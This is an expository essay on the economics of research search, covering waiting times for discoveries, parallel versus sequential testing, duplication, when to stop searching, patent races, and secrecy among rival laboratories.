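*A Model of Research, Patenting, and Productivity Growth* (Kortum, 1994), an earlier version, leaves out such learning to keep the model simple. When Kortum sets the model's response to research to match statistical estimates, industrial research explains only 10 to 20 per cent of observed productivity growth. The search model can therefore reproduce the trends without accounting for most of the growth.

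### When designs are combinations

New designs often combine old ones, so each invention gives inventors more designs to try. Weitzman (1998), in *Recombinant Growth*, builds a growth model on this idea and concludes that growth is limited by people's capacity to process possible ideas, not by the supply of them.

*Taking a stab at some psychohistory*, an essay on the model, starts with a hundred ideas, which form 4,950 pairs. If 1 per cent of these work, inventors gain 49 ideas, and their 149 ideas form 6,076 new pairs. The number of untested pairs rises slowly for a few rounds, then jumps from fewer than two million in one round to more than 150 million in the next. If a test costs a million dollars, the entire US economy of 2020 could pay for only 21 million tests a year. From then on, the research budget limits the pace of invention, and extra combinations make no difference. Growth can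 still be steady, but only if the share of combinations that work doesn't fall.

Jones adds combinations to Kortum's model and asks how they change the kind of tail that growth requires. He proves that as the number of attempts, *n*, increases, *n* times the share of possible designs better than the best one found settles into a stable distribution with mean one. This lets us calculate how fast the best design improves for any continuous distribution and any number of attempts. With an exponential tail, the best design improves with the logarithm of *n*. If the number of attempts grows by a constant percentage a year, the best design then improves by a constant amount each year, which is a shrinking percentage.

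If researchers can include or leave out each of *N* ingredients, there are 2^*N* recipes, and the logarithm of that number is proportional to *N*. With an exponential tail of mean 1, the best recipe has an expected productivity of 14.4 with 20 ingredients and 28.3 with 40. If the number of ingredients grows by 2 per cent a year, productivity grows at the same rate in the long run, even without a Pareto tail.

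| Tail | Attempts grow by a constant percentage | Ingredients grow by a constant percentage, with every recipe evaluated |
|---|---|---|
| Gompertz (thinner than exponential) | Growth slows | Best rises by a constant amount, so growth slows |
| Normal | Growth slows | Steady growth at half the rate of ingredients |
| Exponential | Growth slows | Steady growth at the rate of ingredients |
| Lognormal | Growth slows | Growth accelerates |
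| Pareto | Steady growth | Growth explodes |

Jones therefore still needs an assumption about the tail, though a less unusual one than Kortum's. The normal and exponential distributions satisfy this assumption, but the lognormal, in which the logarithm of quality is normal, does not.

Patent counts offer a way to choose between the models. Kortum's model implies a constant number of patents per year, because each patent is a large improvement. In Jones's model, thin tails make improvements small, so the number must grow. US inventors received about 40,000 patents in each of 1915, 1950 and 1985, which fits Kortum's model, but in 2019 they received 186,000, and foreign inventors received another 204,000. Between 1950 and 1990, before the sharpest increase, patenting grew in 121 of 129 technology classes.

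This favours Jones's model, but a patent may not mean the same thing in 2019 as in 1950, because the law has changed. Jones also cites a count of breakthrough patents, identified from their text, which rose more than twentyfold over the twentieth century but was fairly flat between 1950 and 1980. Kortum leaves foreign inventors' patents out of his count because most of them result from research done elsewhere, while Jones includes them because growth depends on the ideas a country uses.

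### Can anyone evaluate every recipe?

Adding one ingredient doubles the number of recipes, so by the record result, each new ingredient has an even chance of improving the best recipe. In Jones's model this applies to each product separately, so a new alloy would have an even chance of improving the best recipe for bread.

The model also requires researchers to evaluate all the new recipes, and 266 ingredients allow about 10⁸⁰ recipes, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe. *Taking a stab at some psychohistory* points out that if each evaluation uses real resources, Jones's result fails. Budgets grow exponentially at best, but the required number of evaluations grows faster, so progress slows.

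Jones replies that perhaps only good ideas take time to evaluate. Researchers can dismiss a bad idea like chicken ice cream at once, and chess grandmasters often find the best move among a rapidly growing number of possibilities. In the simplest version of his model, the number of record-setting ideas per researcher stays constant, so the workload seems manageable.

This reply conflicts with another of his assumptions, that the quality of each recipe is an independent draw. If the draws are independent, experience with other recipes tells people nothing about a new one, and they can't dismiss it without testing it. Chess grandmasters can ignore most moves because positions resemble one another. Similarly, people can screen recipes without testing each one only if recipes with similar ingredients tend to have similar quality.

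Jones leaves correlated draws to later work, but expects his results to hold if the correlation falls quickly as recipes become less similar. Each group of related recipes would then act like a single independent draw. For example, if recipes came in groups of a thousand, all equally good within a group, the expected best with an exponential tail would be 6.9 lower, but long-run growth would be the same.

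Stronger correlation can make the search easy. If each ingredient adds or subtracts a fixed amount of quality, researchers can test ingredients one at a time, as with the lock whose dials click. They then need 266 tests instead of 10⁸⁰. If new ingredients are as useful as old ones on average, the best recipe still improves in proportion to the number of ingredients. So combinations could sustain growth without an exhaustive search, but only if their effects are regular enough for researchers to learn.

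Repeated attempts by the same people are not fully independent either. Yin and colleagues model an attempt as a set of parts. For each part, people reuse the best version from their last few attempts or make a new one at random. If they look back over too few attempts, they lose good versions and quality stalls. If they look back over more than a critical number, quality keeps rising and each new attempt takes less time. In the data on grants, start-ups and attacks, people who eventually succeeded made attempts at ever shorter intervals. Those who never succeeded showed no such trend, even though the two groups had started equally well. The intervals are only indirect evidence of reuse, but they suggest that some people build on their earlier attempts while others more or less start afresh each time.

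### How far away a decisive design is

A *decisive design* achieves a goal all at once. If a design must exceed some quality threshold to be decisive, the search again has a yes-or-no target, and the success density is the share of designs above the threshold. That share depends heavily on the tail of the quality distribution.

Suppose a field has made a million attempts and continues to make 100,000 a year, and its best design so far is as good as the expected best of a million attempts. The table shows the expected wait for a design that is 10 per cent better, or twice as good.

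| Tail | 10 per cent better | Twice as good |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform between 0 and 1 | Never | Never |
| Normal | 230 years | About 10¹⁷ years |
| Exponential | 75 years | 32 million years |
| Pareto, exponent 2 | 38 years | 126 years |

Doubling the threshold squares the expected number of attempts if the tail is exponential, but only quadruples it if the tail is Pareto with exponent 2. Past results don't settle which tail applies, because they show its shape only up to the best design so far, and the threshold lies beyond that. A forecaster who extends the curve assumes that rarer designs follow the same pattern as those already found.

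The record result does give an upper limit on the chance of success that is the same for every tail, because a decisive design has to beat everything that came before it. If attempts are independent and the distribution stays the same, a forecaster who knows only how many attempts have failed should give at most an even chance that a decisive design appears before the number of attempts doubles. A higher forecast needs evidence that new attempts come from a better distribution than the old ones, as they did when the breeders in Barbados began to choose which plants to cross.

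## Theory: what more investment does to the waiting time

In the basic model, doubling the number of attempts per year halves the expected wait. Doubling the money may not halve it, because every test takes time however many run at once, extra teams may repeat each other's work, and attempts made at the same time can't use each other's results. But a search whose budget grows every year can finish centuries earlier than one with a constant budget.

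### The floor set by test time

Suppose each test takes a year and succeeds with probability 0.01. A single team waits 100 years on average. If *n* teams test different designs at the same time, they all fail in a given year with probability 0.99^*n*, so at least one succeeds with probability 1 − 0.99^*n*. The expected wait in years is one divided by this probability, and the expected number of tests is *n* times the wait.

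| Teams | Expected wait | Expected number of tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 years | 100 |
| 10 | 10.5 years | 105 |
| 100 | 1.6 years | 158 |
| 200 | 1.2 years | 231 |
| 1,000 | 1.0 years | 1,000 |

Going from one team to ten saves almost 90 years and takes about five extra tests, while going from 100 to 1,000 saves seven months and takes 842 extra tests. Doubling the number of teams roughly halves the wait as long as *np* is well below 1, meaning that all of a year's tests will probably fail. Once *np* is well above 1, most of the tests are redundant.

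Adding teams cannot bring the wait below one year, but shortening the test can. Halving the length of a test halves the wait, however many teams there are.

The catalyst search described earlier has an expected wait of 1,000 years, far above this floor. Even if each test took a year, a hundred times as many attempts would cut that wait to about ten and a half years.

### Paying for speed

Funders who want results sooner usually have to pay for tests that a slower search would have avoided. Scherer (1966), in *Time-Cost Tradeoffs in Uncertain Empirical Research Projects*, considers a project with a fixed list of approaches, each of which takes one period to test. With ten approaches, each with a 20 per cent chance of working, the project has an 89 per cent chance of success under any schedule, so the schedule affects only the time and the cost.

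| Schedule | Expected time | Expected number of tests |
|---|---|---|
| All ten at once | 1.0 periods | 10.0 |
| Five per period | 1.3 periods | 6.6 |
| Two per period | 2.5 periods | 5.0 |
| One per period | 4.5 periods | 4.5 |

Going from one test per period to two shortens the wait by two periods and adds half a test. Going from five to ten shortens it by only a third of a period and adds 3.4 tests. Scherer finds the same pattern when the approaches differ in cost or in their chance of success. Speeding up also raises the cost more when the funder wants a higher chance of success. Running every approach in one period instead of spreading them over 25 costs 1.4 times as much if the project has a 50 per cent chance of success, and 4.3 times as much if it has a 99 per cent chance.

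If there is a deadline and no reward for finishing early, the cheapest schedule starts slowly, because an early success makes most of the tests unnecessary. For 60 approaches with a 5 per cent chance each and six periods, Scherer calculates that the best schedule is 6, 7, 8, 10, 12 and 17 tests per period. But this is only 3.3 per cent cheaper than testing ten per period.

How much to spend on finishing sooner depends on the size of the benefits, which begin only when the project succeeds. In Scherer's simulations, larger annual benefits justified trying more approaches per period. Profit depended heavily on the number of approaches per period and much less on the number of periods planned, because a success may come before the later periods begin.

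*Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (Scherer, 2011) recalls that General Bernard Schriever, who ran the US Air Force's ballistic missile programme, insisted that the quickest approach was also the cheapest. An example that the economist Richard Nelson published in 1961 partly supports him. The Air Force wants a new fighter aircraft, and each prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months. Each design has a 40 per cent chance of proving easy to complete in tests, in which case finishing it takes another $50 million and 20 months. Otherwise, finishing it takes another $100 million and 50 months. If the Air Force builds several prototypes, it completes one of them, choosing an easy design if there is one.

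| Strategy | Expected cost | Expected time |
|---|---|---|
| One prototype | $90.0 million | 58.0 months |
| Two at once | $88.0 million | 50.8 months |
| Three at once | $90.8 million | 46.5 months |
| Four at once | $96.5 million | 43.9 months |
| Up to three, one after another | $80.4 million | 65.7 months |

Building two prototypes at once is both faster and cheaper than building one. The second costs $10 million, but it lowers the chance of having to complete a difficult design from 60 to 36 per cent, which saves $12 million on average. If the Air Force is willing to pay $1 million for each month saved, building three at once is best.

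Scherer added the strategy in the last row, which Nelson had left out. The Air Force builds one prototype and replaces it with another only if the first turns out to be difficult. This strategy is the cheapest in the table but also the slowest, so a faster result does cost more. If each month of waiting is valued at $1 million, building three prototypes at once is still better by about $9 million.

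Nelson (1959), in *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, recommends parallel projects most clearly when the Air Force wants a large technical advance, doesn't know which design is best, and can build prototypes for a small fraction of the total cost. If time is valuable enough, parallel projects can make sense even when each one is expensive. Scherer gives the example of the atomic bomb, for which the US authorities initially backed five ways of producing fissionable material, at an estimated cost of about $100 million each, and took four into production. Expert opinion about which method was most promising changed several times between 1940 and 1943, so backing only the early favourite could easily have failed.

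### Learning between tests

In Scherer's basic model, a failed test doesn't change the other approaches' chances of success. When a test result does change those chances, there is more reason to wait for it before running more tests. *Parallel and Sequential Testing of Design Alternatives* (Loch, Terwiesch and Thomke, 1999) studies a case in which exactly one of *N* candidates is the best design, so each failure makes each remaining candidate more likely to be the best. Each test costs *c*, and each round of testing causes a delay that costs *d*.

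Suppose there are 100 equally likely candidates, a test costs $1,000 and the delay from each round costs $10,000. The best plan is to test 40 candidates, then 30, then 20, then 10, stopping when one succeeds. On average this takes two rounds and 65 tests, for a total of $85,000. Testing all of them at once would cost $110,000, and testing them one at a time would cost $555,500 on average.

Batches shrink from round to round in Loch and colleagues' model but grow in Scherer's schedule. Scherer's planner gains nothing by finishing before the deadline and can leave most tests until the end. In Loch and colleagues' model, every round adds a cost, so it is better to test many candidates early.

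The best number of batches grows roughly with the square root of 2*cN*/*d*. With four times as many candidates, the example needs eight batches instead of four. Cheaper tests favour larger batches, and Loch and colleagues report that drug companies went from testing five or ten compounds at a time to hundreds or thousands. Faster tests favour smaller batches. Car designers who simulate a prototype on a computer get the result almost at once and can use it to choose the next design. Investment in better testing can therefore make a search more parallel if it makes tests cheaper, or more sequential if it makes them faster.

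The ranking model of Agrawal and colleagues gives a similar result. In the earlier table with eight designs, researchers with the strong predictive model would test up to three designs in sequence but only two in parallel. The third test is useful only if the first two fail, and researchers testing in parallel would have to pay for it before finding out. Their expected profit is 0.61 in sequence and 0.54 in parallel.

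This comparison ignores the time that sequential tests take. At an annual interest rate of 10 per cent, parallel testing becomes more profitable if each test takes longer than about ten years. With the weak model the threshold is about six years, and with no model it is seven and a half. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that better predictions could move research from parallel to sequential testing, but in this example a modest improvement favours parallel testing.

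Faster tests help sequential searches most, because these wait for several results in a row. Laboratories that test in sequence therefore have more reason to invest in speed, which in turn gives them more reason to test in sequence. Agrawal and colleagues conclude that research can settle into either a slow, parallel system or a fast, sequential one. They think the fast system may be better for society, but that laboratories can get stuck in the slow one because switching requires investment and reorganisation. Governments have begun to subsidise automated laboratories similar to CRESt, and in 2023 Canada awarded one of the largest federal research grants in its history to such a project.

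### Duplication

Extra teams also speed up a search less if they try the same designs as everyone else. Economists often model this by making the effective search rate, which counts only attempts that don't duplicate others, proportional to *R*^*λ*, where *R* is research effort and *λ* is between 0 and 1. The expected wait is then proportional to 1/*R*^*λ*. The table shows what happens to a wait of 1,000 years.

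| *λ* | Wait with twice the effort | Wait with ten times the effort | Effort needed to halve the wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no duplication) | 500 years | 100 years | 2 times |
| 0.75 | 595 years | 178 years | 2.5 times |
| 0.5 | 707 years | 316 years | 4 times |
| 0.25 | 841 years | 562 years | 16 times |

Treating the exponent *λ* as constant is a simplification. Suppose that each team picks one design at random from the same list of 100, without knowing what the others have picked. Doubling the number of teams from 10 to 20 nearly doubles the search rate, from 9.6 different designs on average to 18.2, which corresponds to a *λ* of 0.93. Doubling it from 100 to 200 raises the average only from 63 designs to 87, which corresponds to a *λ* of 0.45.

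If the teams picked from a billion designs instead, even a million of them would rarely choose the same one. So duplication depends less on the size of the design space than on how much researchers agree about which designs are promising. Researchers can avoid much of this duplication by sharing their plans and failures, though rivals often have reasons not to.

The exponent *λ* applies to research effort, which may not grow in proportion to the budget. If there are few qualified researchers, some of the extra money goes to higher salaries. If *λ* is 0.5 and doubling the budget pays for only 50 per cent more research, the wait shortens by 18 per cent.

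### When the search rate grows

So far the budget has been constant. Let *D* be the difficulty, measured as the number of attempts needed before success, and suppose that the search rate starts at *r* and grows continuously at rate *g*. After *t* years, researchers have made *r*(e^(*gt*) − 1)/*g* attempts. Setting this equal to *D* and solving for *t* gives

*t* = ln(1 + *gD*/*r*)/*g*.

A search that needs 100 million attempts and starts at 100,000 a year takes 1,000 years without growth and 19 years with 30 per cent growth. Needing ten times as many attempts raises the wait to 10,000 years without growth, but adds only about eight years with 30 per cent growth.

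| Growth rate | 10 million attempts | 100 million | 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 years | 1,000 years | 10,000 years |
| 3 per cent | 46 years | 114 years | 190 years |
| 10 per cent | 24 years | 46 years | 69 years |
| 30 per cent | 11 years | 19 years | 27 years |

Once *gD*/*r* is large, making the problem ten times as difficult adds 2.3/*g* years, however difficult it was to begin with. The growth rate matters far more. If growth is 15 per cent instead of 30, the search takes 33 years instead of 19. A forecaster would have to underestimate *D* about 75-fold to get the date wrong by as much. Duplication can also slow growth this much, since if effort grows by 30 per cent a year and *λ* is 0.5, the effective search rate grows by only 15 per cent.

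A larger budget also shortens the wait less than it would if the search rate were constant. If funders spend twice the original amount in every year of the 19-year search, success comes after 16.7 years. The 2.3 years saved is the time the search rate takes to double anyway. About half of the attempts fall in the last 2.3 years, so what researchers do in the first decade has little effect on when the search succeeds.

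Growth also reduces the effect of luck. If the number of attempts is random and averages 100 million, the middle 90 per cent of waits range from nine to 23 years with 30 per cent growth, compared with about 50 to 3,000 years at a constant rate. The expected search time with growth is 17 years. The hazard rate starts at one in a thousand per year and reaches about 30 per cent per year after 19 years. A forecast can therefore look precise even if the forecaster knows *p* only roughly, as long as the growth continues.

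But sustained growth is expensive. If each attempt costs $1,000, the annual budget rises from $100 million to $30 billion over the 19 years. For the problem that is ten times as difficult, the budget has to reach $300 billion. Cheaper attempts would reduce these sums, but the cost per attempt may not keep falling either.

Suppose growth stops after ten years. By then researchers have made 6.4 million attempts and are making two million a year, so they need another 47 years, or 57 in total. If the problem is ten times as difficult, the total is 505 years. If growth stops after 15 years instead, the totals are 23 years for the original problem and 123 for the harder one. Once the search rate is constant again, most of the remaining wait is proportional to *D*, and an error in *D* matters as much as it did in the basic model. A forecaster who relies on growth to make *D* unimportant therefore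 has to explain why growth will last until the discovery.

### When to persist, switch or stop

The growth formula assumes that people keep searching until they succeed. In the basic model, they should if the search was worth starting, because failures don't lower the chance that the next attempt succeeds.

It can make sense to stop if failures are evidence that the search is hopeless. Suppose a company has one project, with a 50 per cent chance that it can work. If it can, each year of research has a 10 per cent chance of success. The prize is $100 million and each year of research costs $2 million. Each failure makes it less likely that the project can work, and after 14 failed years the chance is below 20 per cent. The expected return from another year is then less than $2 million, so the company should stop. Economists call this a *bandit model*, after the slot machine.

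*Never-ending Search for Innovation* (Benkert and Letina, 2025) reaches a different conclusion for a search with many projects, of which at most one works. If there are 100 equally promising projects and a 50 per cent chance that one of them works, each has a 0.5 per cent chance. After 50 failures, the chance that any project works has fallen to one in three, but it is spread over only 50 projects, so each has a 0.67 per cent chance. After 90 failures, each of the remaining ten has a 0.91 per cent chance. Each failure therefore makes the researcher more pessimistic about the whole search but more optimistic about each untested project.

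In Benkert and Letina's model, projects also differ in cost, and the researcher tests the cheapest first. Benkert and Letina prove that if the search is worth starting, the researcher should test at least one project in every period until one succeeds. Stopping after a period of failures would be a mistake, because the researcher would have stopped at a project that was barely too expensive to be worth testing, and the latest failures make that project more promising.

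The search intensity still falls towards zero, because costs rise without limit. With a prize of $10 million in the example above, no single test is worth more than $100,000. The researcher therefore never tests the most expensive projects and may search forever even if one of them would work. Benkert and Letina warn funders against ending a search just because it has gone on for a long time.

The proof assumes that the researcher can always test a slightly larger share of the projects at slightly higher cost. Real projects often come in large units. If the next one costs $200,000 and can't be divided, the researcher in the example should stop. The result is more useful as a warning that a project's own failures and the failures of its alternatives have opposite effects on its chances of success.

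These effects combine when nobody knows how difficult the problem is. Wu (2026), in *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty*, gives the example of a computer scientist who wants to build artificial general intelligence but doesn't know which architecture would work or at what scale. If one architecture fails, it may be the wrong one, or it may be the right one but need more work.

In Wu's model, the solver can pay to think of a new approach at any time. Each approach is either valid or flawed, and work on a valid one succeeds at a rate that depends on whether the problem is easy or hard. If the solver knows the difficulty, the best policy is to work on each approach for the same length of time, then drop it for good. That time is longer if new approaches are expensive and shorter if valid ones succeed quickly.

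If the difficulty is unknown, the solver should alternate between trying new approaches and returning to old ones. In one of Wu's examples, each approach has a 75 per cent chance of being valid, and the problem is equally likely to be easy or hard. Valid approaches succeed twice as fast if the problem is easy. The solver works on the first approach for 1.06 units of time, then on the second for the same amount of time. If neither has succeeded, the solver divides the next 0.13 units between them before trying a third.

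The solver goes back to the first approach because the second failure suggests that the problem is hard, which would partly explain the first failure. While the solver works on the second approach without success, the chance that the problem is hard rises from 60 to 69 per cent. Even a valid approach is more likely to fail on a hard problem, so the chance that the first approach is valid rises from 41 to 43 per cent. A new approach also becomes less attractive, because it will probably take longer to succeed. The solver gives every approach more time as failures accumulate.

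Wu also shows when the solver should stop looking for new approaches. If a hard problem is slow but possible to solve, the solver should never stop looking, even if a problem known to be hard would not have been worth starting. After enough work without success, the solver concludes that all the existing approaches are flawed. Work on flawed approaches reveals nothing about the problem's difficulty, so the solver's estimate of the difficulty moves back towards its initial level, at which a new approach was worth looking for. But if a hard problem is impossible, there is a maximum number of approaches to try. The solver then keeps working on those approaches, because work is free in this model. A solver with salaries to pay or other problems to work on might do better to give up entirely.

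Who pays for the search also affects how soon researchers switch approaches. Wu considers an entrepreneur who bears the cost of finding new approaches but must share the reward with an investor. The entrepreneur tries too few approaches and spends too long on each. A larger share of the reward would correct this, but the investor would then keep less. If they know how difficult the problem is, the investor should offer the larger share for an early success, because an approach added early can still succeed at any later time. If they don't know, both become more pessimistic as failures accumulate, and the investor has a reason to raise the entrepreneur's share later to keep new approaches coming.

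## Theory and data: rivals searching for the same design

A single planner can decide how many designs to test and in what order. When several laboratories look for the same design, each wants to be first and has no reason to consider how its search harms the others. This competition usually brings the discovery sooner, but the laboratories may spend more than necessary, repeat each other's failures and rush their work.

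### The first discovery and one laboratory's own success

Suppose *n* laboratories search independently, each with a constant hazard *h*. The chance that a given laboratory has not succeeded after *t* years is e^(−*ht*), so the chance that none has is e^(−*nht*). Together they are equivalent to one searcher with a hazard of *nh*, and the first discovery takes 1/(*nh*) years on average. Since the laboratories are identical, each has a 1/*n* chance of making that discovery.

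If *h* is 5 per cent a year, a laboratory on its own expects to wait 20 years. Five such laboratories make the first discovery after four years on average, and each has a one in five chance of making it. None is any better at research than before, and if they all kept searching after the first success, each would still take 20 years on average. The second success would come, on average, about nine years after the start and the last after almost 46.

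*Market Structure And Innovation* (Loury, 1979) models a patent race using this arithmetic. If the laboratories' hazards differ and add up to *H*, laboratory *i* has won by time *t* with probability (*h_i*/*H*)(1 − e^(−*Ht*)). The first factor is the laboratory's share of the total hazard, and the second is the probability that any laboratory has won by then. Because the two are multiplied, knowing who won doesn't help predict when. The average wait is four years whichever of the five laboratories wins, so anyone who judges the problem by the winner's time will think it five times easier than it was for any one laboratory.

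### Do rivals make a laboratory spend more or less?

In Loury's model, each firm chooses its hazard by paying a sum at the start, and the first to succeed takes the whole prize. With more rivals, each firm spends less, but the discovery still comes sooner because there are more firms. Lee and Wilde (1980), in *Market Structure And Innovation*, keep the rest of the model but have firms pay a fixed entry cost and then pay as they go until someone wins. Under that assumption, each firm spends more when it has more rivals.

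The table applies both models to a prize of $1 billion, with an interest rate of 5 per cent and no entry cost. A laboratory must spend four times as much to double its hazard, and I have set the cost of research so that a single laboratory waits 20 years in both models.

| Laboratories | Paid at the start: outlay per laboratory | Expected wait | Paid as they go: annual outlay per laboratory | Expected wait |
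|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $125 million | 20 years | $17 million | 20 years |
| 2 | $110 million | 10.7 years | $23 million | 8.5 years |
| 5 | $66 million | 5.5 years | $31 million | 2.9 years |
| 10 | $39 million | 3.6 years | $34 million | 1.4 years |

A new rival lowers a laboratory's chance of winning the prize. If the laboratory pays at the start, its cost stays the same, but if it pays as it goes, the rival also shortens the time for which it has to pay. Rivals also affect how much a laboratory gains by winning early. A laboratory without rivals that fails this year can still win later, so it has less reason to hurry. Rivals make that later chance less valuable, so the laboratory has more to gain from winning now.

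Loury also finds that, for a given number of firms, each spends more than would be best for the group, because some of its spending raises its own chance of winning at the others' expense. If the five laboratories in the table paid at the start and maximised their joint profit, each would spend $22 million instead of $66 million, and they would wait 9.6 years instead of 5.5. The faster race is wasteful only if the prize equals the full value of the discovery, and if the public gains much more than the winner does, the extra speed may be worth the money.

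It is unclear whether firms respond to each other in this way. *Racing To Invest?*, a study of drug discovery, found only a weak correlation between rival companies' research spending after allowing for shocks that affected them all. Companies' research was also more productive when their rivals got good results. In both race models, a rival's success can only hurt a company, so the models leave out whatever companies learn from one another.

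### Searching the same places

Adding up hazards assumes that laboratories don't repeat each other's failures. Fershtman and Rubinstein (1997), in *A Simple Model of Equilibrium in Search Procedures*, ask whether rivals would avoid this overlap if they could choose where to look. Two players search *N* boxes, one of which contains a prize. Each player first buys search units, and each unit opens one box per period. Each player sees how many units the other has bought, but not which boxes the other has opened.

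The two players would waste the least effort by dividing the boxes between them. But if one player follows a known order, the other can open each box one period earlier and will almost always win, so both have to be unpredictable. When the search lasts at least three periods, each box has the same chance of being opened in every period, and the two players often open the same empty ones.

Suppose there are 100 boxes, the prize is $100 million and a search unit costs $4.8 million. Each player buys ten units, paying $48 million for an even chance of the prize. A single unit would eventually have found the prize for $4.8 million. The table shows how long the search takes.

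| Searchers, with ten units each | Expected time |
|---|---|
| One player | 5.5 periods |
| Two players in independent random orders | 3.9 periods |
| Two players who divide the boxes | 3.0 periods |

In a large space with only one working design, two rivals who search independently take about a third longer to find it than two who divide the space between them. With ten working designs, they take only about 5 per cent longer to find one, because someone usually succeeds before the two searches have overlapped much.

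Competition also changes the order of search. In the ranking models described earlier, a searcher who faces equal prizes and costs always tests the likeliest design first. Fershtman and Rubinstein show that a rival can exploit this. If one player is certain to open the likeliest box immediately, the other does better to leave that box until last and get a head start on the others. In the example with ten units each, neither player can safely commit to opening a particular box first unless it is at least 1.8 times as likely as any other to hold the prize. Both may therefore leave the most promising design untested at the start.

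### Public failures and partial coordination

If everyone can see which designs have failed, rivals no longer repeat old failures, but they may still test the same design at the same time. Matros and Smirnov (2016), in *Duplicative search*, model this as two players looking for treasure on an island. In each period, they see where either of them has searched and decide how much more to search. If they find the treasure at the same time, neither gains anything, as when two firms release the same product and compete away the profit.

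If searching the whole island once costs 30 per cent of the treasure's value and the players can't coordinate, each searches 70 per cent of the island in the first period. Together they cover 91 per cent of it, including 49 per cent that both search. Each has a 21 per cent chance of finding the treasure alone and spends 21 per cent of the treasure's value, so the expected profit is zero. Matros and Smirnov prove that this holds for any size of island that is worth searching.

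A little coordination recovers much of the loss. If the players can avoid a quarter of the overlap, each searches two thirds of the island, together they cover all of it, and each expects a profit of 13 per cent of the treasure's value. With perfect coordination, each searches half and expects 35 per cent. Matros and Smirnov conclude that even rough public information about research plans, such as a register of forthcoming clinical trials, could prevent much of the waste. However, coordination doesn't always speed up the discovery. On some larger islands, uncoordinated players search faster because each ignores the loss it causes the other.

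Some duplication is also useful. If one approach is much more promising than the others, it may be best for two firms to work on it at once. Chatterjee and Evans (2004), in *Rivals' Search for Buried Treasure*, study two firms that choose between two projects in each period. Only one project is right, and each firm can see the other's past choices. If the projects differ only in their chance of being right, competition leads to the best allocation. If they also differ in cost, the firms may duplicate too much or too little.

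Reducing the number of rivals also has mixed effects. Letina (2016), in *The road not taken*, finds that a merger reduces duplication but also the variety of projects that firms develop. The loss of variety may matter more to a forecaster, because a design that nobody tries can't be discovered.

### Secret dead ends

The overlap is worst when firms have a reason to hide their failures. Akcigit and Liu (2013), in *The Role of Information in Innovation and Competition*, mention two cases from mathematics. Andrew Wiles worked on Fermat's Last Theorem in secret for eight years. In the Polymath Project, 27 mathematicians shared their ideas and mistakes on a blog and solved a difficult problem in 37 days. The problems were too different for a fair comparison of speed, but the Polymath contributors didn't have to repeat each other's mistakes.

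Akcigit and Liu model two firms that start on the same risky project, which may be a dead end. Either firm can switch to a safe project with a smaller prize. A firm that discovers the dead end says nothing and moves to the safe project, where it has no competition while its rival continues with the risky one.

This silence wastes research. The rival keeps working on a project that cannot succeed, and it may give up on one that can because it doesn't know what the other firm's silence means. In an example based on drug industry figures, both firms begin with a 17 per cent chance that the risky project will work. After 36 months without news, the weaker firm puts the chance at about 6 per cent and leaves, even though the stronger firm may not have found anything yet.

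| | Firms hide dead ends | Firms share dead ends |
|---|---|---|
| Research on risky projects per successful drug | 14.9 firm-years | 11 firm-years |
| Cost per successful drug | $499 million | $382 million |

Secrecy therefore adds about a third to the research needed for each drug. The loss hardly depends on the value of the safe project. Even if that project has a net return of only one dollar, secrecy costs $19.3 million, or 12 per cent of the value the firms could have created together. If the project were worth nothing, a firm would gain nothing by hiding a dead end. These figures illustrate the model and do not measure actual duplication, since Akcigit and Liu based the inputs on industry averages and assumed that every firm hides its failures whenever doing so is profitable.

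They also calculate what payment would persuade a firm to report a dead end. If the safe project has a net return of $1 million, about $500,000 for the weaker firm or $200,000 for the stronger one would be enough, and would recover the whole loss of almost $20 million. The firms would have to prove that their failures were genuine, and Akcigit and Liu don't claim that the scheme is practical.

Companies learn from their rivals' failures when they can see them. Bobtcheff, Levy and Mariotti cite a 2021 study by Krieger, who found that drug companies were more likely to drop a project after a rival with similar technology left the race. A rival's exit improves the remaining companies' chance of being first, so those that dropped their projects in response must have taken the exit as bad news about the technology.

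### Races in structural biology

Races are hard to study because losers often leave no record. Structural biology is an exception. Researchers who work out the three-dimensional shape of a protein deposit their results in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, in a standard form that includes objective measures of quality. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, used the archive to identify teams that had raced to solve the same structure and compare what happened to winners and losers.

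The losers' papers were less likely to appear in top journals and received 21 per cent fewer citations. In an earlier draft, Hill and Stein (2023) found that losing teams were only 2.6 per cent less likely to publish. The winner therefore takes much less than the whole prize assumed in patent-race models, so scientists should have less reason to race than those models imply. But scientists overestimate the penalty for losing; according to Kellogg Insight (2025), they expected a losing team to receive 59 per cent fewer citations, nearly three times the actual loss.

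This fear seems to affect how they work. In the model in *Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025), scientists decide how long to let a project mature. Waiting longer improves the results but raises the risk of losing the race. The most promising projects attract the most competitors, so the model predicts that scientists will rush them most. As the model predicts, structures in the archive that looked more promising in advance attracted more competition, and scientists finished them faster and to a lower standard. According to Kellogg Insight, scientists finished the most competitive projects two months faster.

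Promising structures might also differ in other ways that affect quality. To check this, Hill and Stein looked separately at scientists whose jobs depend less on publishing first, and found weaker relationships among them. This makes competition a more likely cause, although such scientists may also choose different projects. Hill and Stein estimate that bringing the structures rushed since 1971 up to standard would cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion.

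The result matters for dating a discovery as well as for its quality. In the models, an attempt either succeeds or fails, but a laboratory in a race can announce a design before it works properly. A forecaster then has to decide whether the search ended when the design was announced or when it was later fixed.

### Simultaneous discovery

Historians have long noticed that scientists often make the same discovery independently. The sociologist Robert Merton assembled 264 such cases in 1961. The basic race model predicts this whenever many people are searching. If the five laboratories described earlier all keep going after the first success, the chance that a second one succeeds within a year is 18 per cent. With 20 such laboratories, it is 61 per cent.

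Frequent simultaneous discoveries suggest that the total search rate was high compared with the difficulty of the problem, and that removing any one searcher would have delayed the result only slightly. But they can also happen when few people are searching, if a new instrument or an earlier result makes a discovery possible for everyone at about the same time.

A collection of known cases also can't show what share of discoveries were made independently more than once. *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios* (1987) points out that the number of simultaneous discoveries understates the amount of duplicated research. Many researchers who were close behind presumably stopped when they heard of the discovery, and others had spent years on the same problem without getting close.

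### When some laboratories pause

The race model also gives a rough estimate of the delay when some laboratories stop searching for a while. Let the total hazard be *H*, and suppose that laboratories with a share *s* of it stop for a time *t*. The chance that the pause prevents a discovery is about *sHt*. If it does, the world waits another 1/*H* years on average. The expected delay is therefore *sHt* × 1/*H*, or *st*.

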